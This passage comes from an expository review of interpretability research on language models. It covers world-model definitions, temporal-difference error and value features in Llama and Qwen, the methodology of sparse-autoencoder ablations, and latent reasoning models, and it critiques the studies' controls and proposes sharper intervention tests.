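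People often describe the decoded board as a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, who had all worked on the original Othello study, propose a stricter use of the term. A simple function, such as a linear one, must recover a simplified state of the world from the activations. They then add further conditions:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function recovers that state from the input.
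- It is emergent if no equally simple function recovers the state from the output.
- It is causal if the state determines some varying aspect of the output, including after an intervention.
- It is local if all this holds only for some inputs, which they think is the most one can expect of a general-purpose system.

Beliefs about Mess3 are not emergent if the output consists of next-symbol probabilities, because a linear formula recovers them from those probabilities. The case for calling the beliefs in Abdullah X's networks learned is weak, because they could be recovered from the last four symbols at least as accurately as from the networks. The case for emergence is stronger for beliefs about the three-digit process, because different beliefs can give the same prediction.

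These conditions concern the state a network represents, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside how actions change that state. A network could satisfy all the conditions while computing the state from a sum of separate corrections or hundreds of local rules. Li and colleagues also accept that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour, and cite the Othello network as one that has a world model but also relies on brittle heuristics.

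## Reward prediction errors in language models

Neuroscientists have looked for reward prediction errors in brain scans and dopamine neurons, and language models may have a counterpart. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* that Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained to predict text, computes temporal difference (TD) errors, a form of reward prediction error, when it learns a task from its prompt. They first posted the claim in October 2024, and the published version adds tests of a simpler rival explanation and of two other models.

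### A game with two choices

Llama read a written record of a game and chose the next move. Each round began with a choice of Left or Right, which led to a state called "apple" or "orange" and earned no points. A second choice of Left or Right then earned points and ended the round. The rewards and transitions were deterministic. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds of each. It scored well above chance, while a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters did not.

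Demircan and colleagues fitted Q-learning to the choices, using a TD error that includes the value of the best next action, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If the best action in the apple state is worth 6 points and the learner still assigns a value of 0 to going there, going there produces an error of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. A short-sighted learner with γ = 0 gets an error of zero because that step gives no reward, so it never forms a preference about the first choice.

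Q-learning had a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the short-sighted learner (lower is better). A model that repeats past choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing. Q-learning's advantage was consistent across games (p = 0.001) but small for any one choice. The two learners treat the second choice identically, so if they share the same softmax setting, the gap of 135 must come from first choices. Averaged over the 2,300 first choices that Llama made itself, the gap means that Q-learning gave Llama's actual choice a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for the short-sighted learner.

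The comparison also omits a learner that plans. In the human two-step task, rare transitions made it possible to tell planners from model-free learners, but Llama's game had none. A planner that remembers where each first choice leads, and what it earned there, would come to prefer the same first choices as a Q-learner.

### Features that follow the error

Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's activations just before each choice and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of its 80 layers. They included games in which the payoffs or transitions changed halfway, because unexpected changes produce large temporal-difference (TD) errors. The feature that correlated most strongly with the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. In individual games, it jumped when the error did, including after the halfway changes.

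This correlation leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained, and it is the highest from a search through all 80 layers. The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the regressor, and they averaged the error over the last four transitions partly because this number suited Llama's activations. TD errors shrink as a learner masters the game, so a feature that merely declines during the game could correlate with them, much as drifting neurons correlate with action values.

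In the second task, Llama read the moves of a Q-learning program crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted the program's next move. The program earned one point for entering the goal and lost one for every other step. Llama predicted the moves better when the text gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was not just continuing a pattern of moves. In four layers, Demircan and colleagues found features that correlated with the program's TD error at 0.75 or more.

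The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 objects, which formed three groups of five with close links within each group, and predicted the next object. Each object had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

A TD learner can learn such a graph by estimating how often the walk will visit each object in future, with later visits counting for less. The resulting table is called the successor representation. A simpler learner just counts how often each object directly follows another, and its error signal is surprise, which is high when an unlikely object comes next. Llama's features matched the TD learner better:

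| | TD learner | Transition counter |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the learned table | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with the error signal | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The evidence for TD learning is stronger than any one of these correlations, since similar features appeared in three quite different tasks. A reviewer suggested that Llama might instead look up what the player did in the best round so far. This rule and Llama made very similar predictions in the small grid, but in a seven-by-seven grid with random starting places, the rule fell to about chance while Llama still learned to predict the moves. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than they matched the rule's values. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers trained specifically for such problems can learn to implement TD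 learning.

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar correlations. But both models played the two-step game worse than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well. If the correlations are about as strong in models that learn the game poorly, they are weak evidence about how Llama learns it.

### Value without value learning

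Once the program has learned, a position d steps from the goal in the grid has a value of about 2 − d, so the values can be approximated from distance alone. The text gives the coordinates of every position, so a model that has inferred the goal's location could calculate that distance without learning any values.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a similar confound in a small transformer trained to find rewards in unfamiliar environments. In grid environments, a linear probe accurately decoded the value of the current position, but it was even more accurate when value was defined by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves available. Their analysis suggests that the network represents its own position and the goal's on an internal map, computes the direction from one to the other and moves that way.

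In branching mazes, the probe could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the whole route. The network seemed to mark the remembered moves that lay on the path to the reward, then look up the mark when it had to choose. It still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its attention to the places between itself and the goal, which counts against planning the route step by step. Value can therefore be decodable in a network with no sign of value-based learning, but this network is far smaller than Llama and was trained differently, so the result does not show what Llama does.

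The graph task has a similar problem. If T is the table of transition probabilities, the successor representation is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where I counts the present visit. A network could therefore count transitions and calculate M without any TD error. A better match to M than to T suggests that Llama represents more than the next step, but does not show how it learned to.

The comparison of error signals may also favour TD learning for an unrelated reason. The error for the successor representation is

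δ = marker for the current object + γM(next object) − M(current object).

The marker is 1 for the current object and 0 for the others. If the estimates start at zero, the first errors equal the marker. A feature that identifies the current object would correlate with the marker, and Llama needs such features to predict the next object by any method. The surprise signal doesn't include the marker, so part of the difference between 0.60 and 0.18 may come from it. Comparing the features with the marker alone would show how much.

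### What the ablations show

Demircan and colleagues then tested whether Llama uses these features. In the two-step game, they set the layer 34 feature to zero before each choice. Llama scored significantly worse, and Q-learning fitted its choices less well. Zeroing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the TD error did not worsen this fit. In the grid, zeroing four TD-like features substantially reduced the accuracy of Llama's predictions, while zeroing control features had little effect. In the graph task, zeroing one feature in layer 64 reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 objects would give 6.7%, so Llama lost about three-tenths of its advantage over guessing.

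These results are good evidence that Llama uses information in the features, but the controls were weak. Features with the lowest correlation may hardly vary during the task, so zeroing them would do little whatever the TD-like features represent. A stricter control would zero features that are as active as the TD-like features but track something else the task requires, such as the current state or the latest reward.

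A fall in performance is also a vague prediction, because a model would do worse if it lost track of its errors, its rewards or its position in the game. Demircan and colleagues did not use the algorithm to calculate how far performance should fall or which choices should change.

Setting the feature to zero may not set the error to zero. Features in this type of autoencoder cannot be negative, so if one feature carries both positive and negative errors, it must represent zero error with a positive value, as a dopamine neuron does with its baseline firing rate. Setting the feature to zero would then represent a large negative error, and a TD learner would come to undervalue whatever it had just done instead of ceasing to learn.

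In another test, Demircan and colleagues multiplied the two-step feature by −10, and the features in later layers became much less correlated with Q-values and TD errors. If the sign of a TD learner's error were reversed, good outcomes would lower the value of the actions that led to them, so the learner should come to prefer the worst actions. That effect is more specific than a general loss of correlation, which could also result from disrupting the layer in some other way.

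In the graph task, TD-like correlations soon recovered in the layers after the ablation, while the match to the successor representation remained weaker. Later layers may contain a backup, as in the hydra effect. But a TD learner calculates its errors from the successor representation, so damage to that representation should also distort the errors. The marker for the current object would survive such damage, so it could supply part of the correlation.

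Autoencoder features raise a further difficulty. *Methodological disaster zone*, a discussion of the method on a Stanford University website, explains that sparse autoencoders always lose some information and that their features are not uniquely determined. The loss cannot explain why the TD ablation did more harm than the control, since both passed through the same autoencoder. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem because another autoencoder trained on the same activations might split the TD feature in two or merge it with another. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task and acknowledge that they do not know which circuits produce the features. Llama may therefore have no single error signal that serves all three tasks.

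### A test with a sign and a size

A more informative experiment would change the error by a known amount and check whether the values and later choices change as the update rule predicts. Suppose Llama is in the apple state, picks Left and receives its points. A researcher then raises the feature by the equivalent of 2 points of error, using the fitted relation between the feature and the error to convert the units. The learning rate in the fitted algorithm was 0.1, so

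change in the value of Left in the apple state = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The values of Right in that state and of both actions in the orange state should not change. If Left and Right had equal values and the softmax setting β is 2, the probability of picking Left on the next visit should rise from 50% to about 60%. Lowering the error by 2 should instead reduce it to about 40%.

The rule also predicts later effects of the change. If Left is the best action in the apple state, the next decision to go there should produce an error about 0.2 higher than without the change, and the value of going there should rise by about 0.02. If Llama then picks Left again for the same points, the error should be 0.2 lower than without the change, and the extra value of Left should shrink to 0.18. If Llama averages errors over several transitions, as the fitted version did, these figures would change, but researchers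 could still calculate them in advance.

Other kinds of signal would respond differently:

| What the feature carries | Raise it by 2 after one choice | Lower it by 2 after one choice | Raise the value of that action by 1 before its next outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A TD error that drives learning | That action's value rises by 0.2 | That action's value falls by 0.2 | The feature falls by 1 |
| The size of the reward | That action's value may rise by 0.2 | That action's value may fall by 0.2 | No change |
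| General progress or confidence | Llama is more likely to continue as it is | Llama is more likely to change course | The feature stays the same or rises |
| Something else the task requires | Llama may play worse | Llama may play worse | No clear prediction |

The last column is necessary because adding 2 to the reward has the same effect on learning as adding 2 to the error, but only the error should fall when the expectation rises. Demircan and colleagues found features that correlate with Q-values, so researchers already have candidates for both interventions.

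A negative result would suggest that Llama, unlike TD learning, does not keep running estimates and correct them with errors. Because the whole record is available before each choice, Llama might instead recalculate every value from the original points, without using the altered error.

### Progress is not a teaching signal

A value signal and an error signal are easy to confuse. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 40%, 40%, 90% and 90% after four steps. A value signal is high after the last two steps, while an error signal is high only after the third, when the chance jumps. For the error to drive learning, it must also change a stored estimate that affects later choices.

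In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a signal of progress in the language model Qwen3-8B. They generated conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Within the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the rule was satisfied from the average activations afterwards. They call the resulting direction in activation space the value axis.

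Activations were further along this direction when the model was confident in its answer to a mathematics problem, and they dropped just before it backtracked. Jiang and colleagues then pushed the activations by varying amounts both ways along this axis. Positive pushes made the model more confident and less likely to backtrack, while negative pushes did the opposite. Effects that depend on the direction and size of the push are better evidence than a drop in performance, because damage alone would be unlikely to raise confidence when the push is positive and lower it when the push is negative.

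But the signal does not behave like an action value. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of one option where it appeared in the user's message, the model did not choose that option more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable an option is. Their interventions did not test whether the signal corrects a stored estimate.

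Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", where a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations. They trained a small network as a probe to predict from these activations whether the model would eventually answer correctly. They then discarded the inputs the probe weighted least, and under 1% of the coordinates were enough to preserve its accuracy.

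These value neurons were tested by zeroing 1% of the coordinates in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measuring the model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The test was repeated in four layers.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random coordinates | 74.6% |
| Those chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Those with the largest weights | 71.6% |
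| Those chosen by Wanda, a method that uses weights and activations | 65.8% |

The effect is large, with accuracy falling to 1.2% in one layer, and a random sample does not reproduce it. Xu and colleagues caution that value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Later layers rescale their inputs according to overall size, so removing a few very large coordinates could disrupt everything else. The probe for the next token gives some evidence against this explanation. It used the same selection procedure, and if that procedure favoured large coordinates, it should have selected many of the same ones for both probes, but the two sets overlapped hardly more than expected by chance. Xu and colleagues still consider the issue unresolved, along with whether probes trained on different answers would select the same neurons.

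They also found that zeroing value neurons in one layer reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 38 and 40 percentage points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. The small change in recall suggests that zeroing these neurons didn't completely disrupt the model. The larger drop in mathematics is weaker evidence that the neurons carry reward, because mathematics requires many steps and small errors at each one can add up. If damage left each step with a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step solution would succeed 36% of the time, while a one-step answer would succeed 95% of the time.

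The signal may also reflect how hard a question looks. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons predicted success with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62 and did better than value neurons in one model.

To look for dopamine neurons in a language model, Xu and colleagues stopped the model after each paragraph of a solution, had it finish the solution many times from that point, and used the share of correct answers as the value. The temporal-difference (TD) error was the change in this value from one paragraph to the next. A probe predicted these errors from a small set of coordinates, and one neuron's activation peaked at important steps and dipped when the model made a mistake.

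The analysis used only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3, so it provides little evidence about small errors. A signal that showed only whether things had become better or worse could also do well on the measure used, which compares rankings. It would score about 0.87 out of 1 if there were equal numbers of gains and losses of varying size. Zeroing value neurons in earlier layers made the errors harder to predict from dopamine neurons in later layers, which suggests a link between the two groups but does not show that the error changes the model's later estimates.

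Dopamine neurons are still useful for guiding search. When a search program generated four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. The search program uses the error signal here, but whether the language model itself uses it to learn remains untested.

Measuring different kinds of failure separately can make such ablations more informative. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes experiments that add autoencoder features to a model at a range of strengths and remove them only where they are normally active. One grader checks whether the answer follows the required format, and another checks whether the reasoning is correct. Grading value-neuron ablations in a similar way could show whether the model had lost the ability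 to reason or mainly failed to produce a usable answer.

### Readable thoughts that change little

Researchers can also compare readable patterns with the results of interventions in latent reasoning models. Before answering, these models carry out several steps in their activations instead of writing them down. Earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search through a graph, or the intermediate results of a calculation, from these activations.

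In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Coconut and CODI, with matched controls. Coconut feeds each thought back into the network to produce the next. A control trained on the same schedule but without this feedback showed the same search-like pattern. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but had a disturbed training schedule showed the reverse pattern, and still got 96% of the graph problems right.

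Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts:

| Model | Graph problems, with thoughts | Graph problems, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's search-like thoughts were therefore almost unnecessary for the graph problems they seemed to solve. In arithmetic, Coconut and CODI performed much worse without the thoughts, but the version with the disturbed schedule performed better.

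Aswal and colleagues also identified the directions in each thought that most affected the answer, and multiplied the activations along them by factors from 0 to 100. On graph problems, removing these directions had little effect, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. A thought can therefore influence an answer that does not normally depend on it. On arithmetic problems, removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while removing random ones did not. Strong amplification changed answers about as often for both. A large enough change in almost any direction can affect a model's behaviour, which is a reason for caution about multiplying a TD feature by −10. Aswal and colleagues also note that such interventions can put a model into states it never normally enters, and that several mechanisms may fit the results.

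### Using model features to improve theories of people

Researchers can also use language-model features to come up with theories and then test them on people. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the autoencoder features of a small Gemma model into 270 "parcels", named by analogy with brain areas. They described each parcel's function and found that changing a parcel's activity tended to shift the model's output in the direction they had predicted from its description.

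Sun and colleagues then had language models simulate people's choices in decision tasks, including a two-step task. Parcel activity suggested strategies that the classical models of human choice had left out. When the researchers revised the classical models to include these strategies, the revised models predicted behaviour better on held-out data. The language model need not implement either the old or the revised algorithm for this method to work, because the researchers use its features only to form hypotheses, which they then test against behavioural data.
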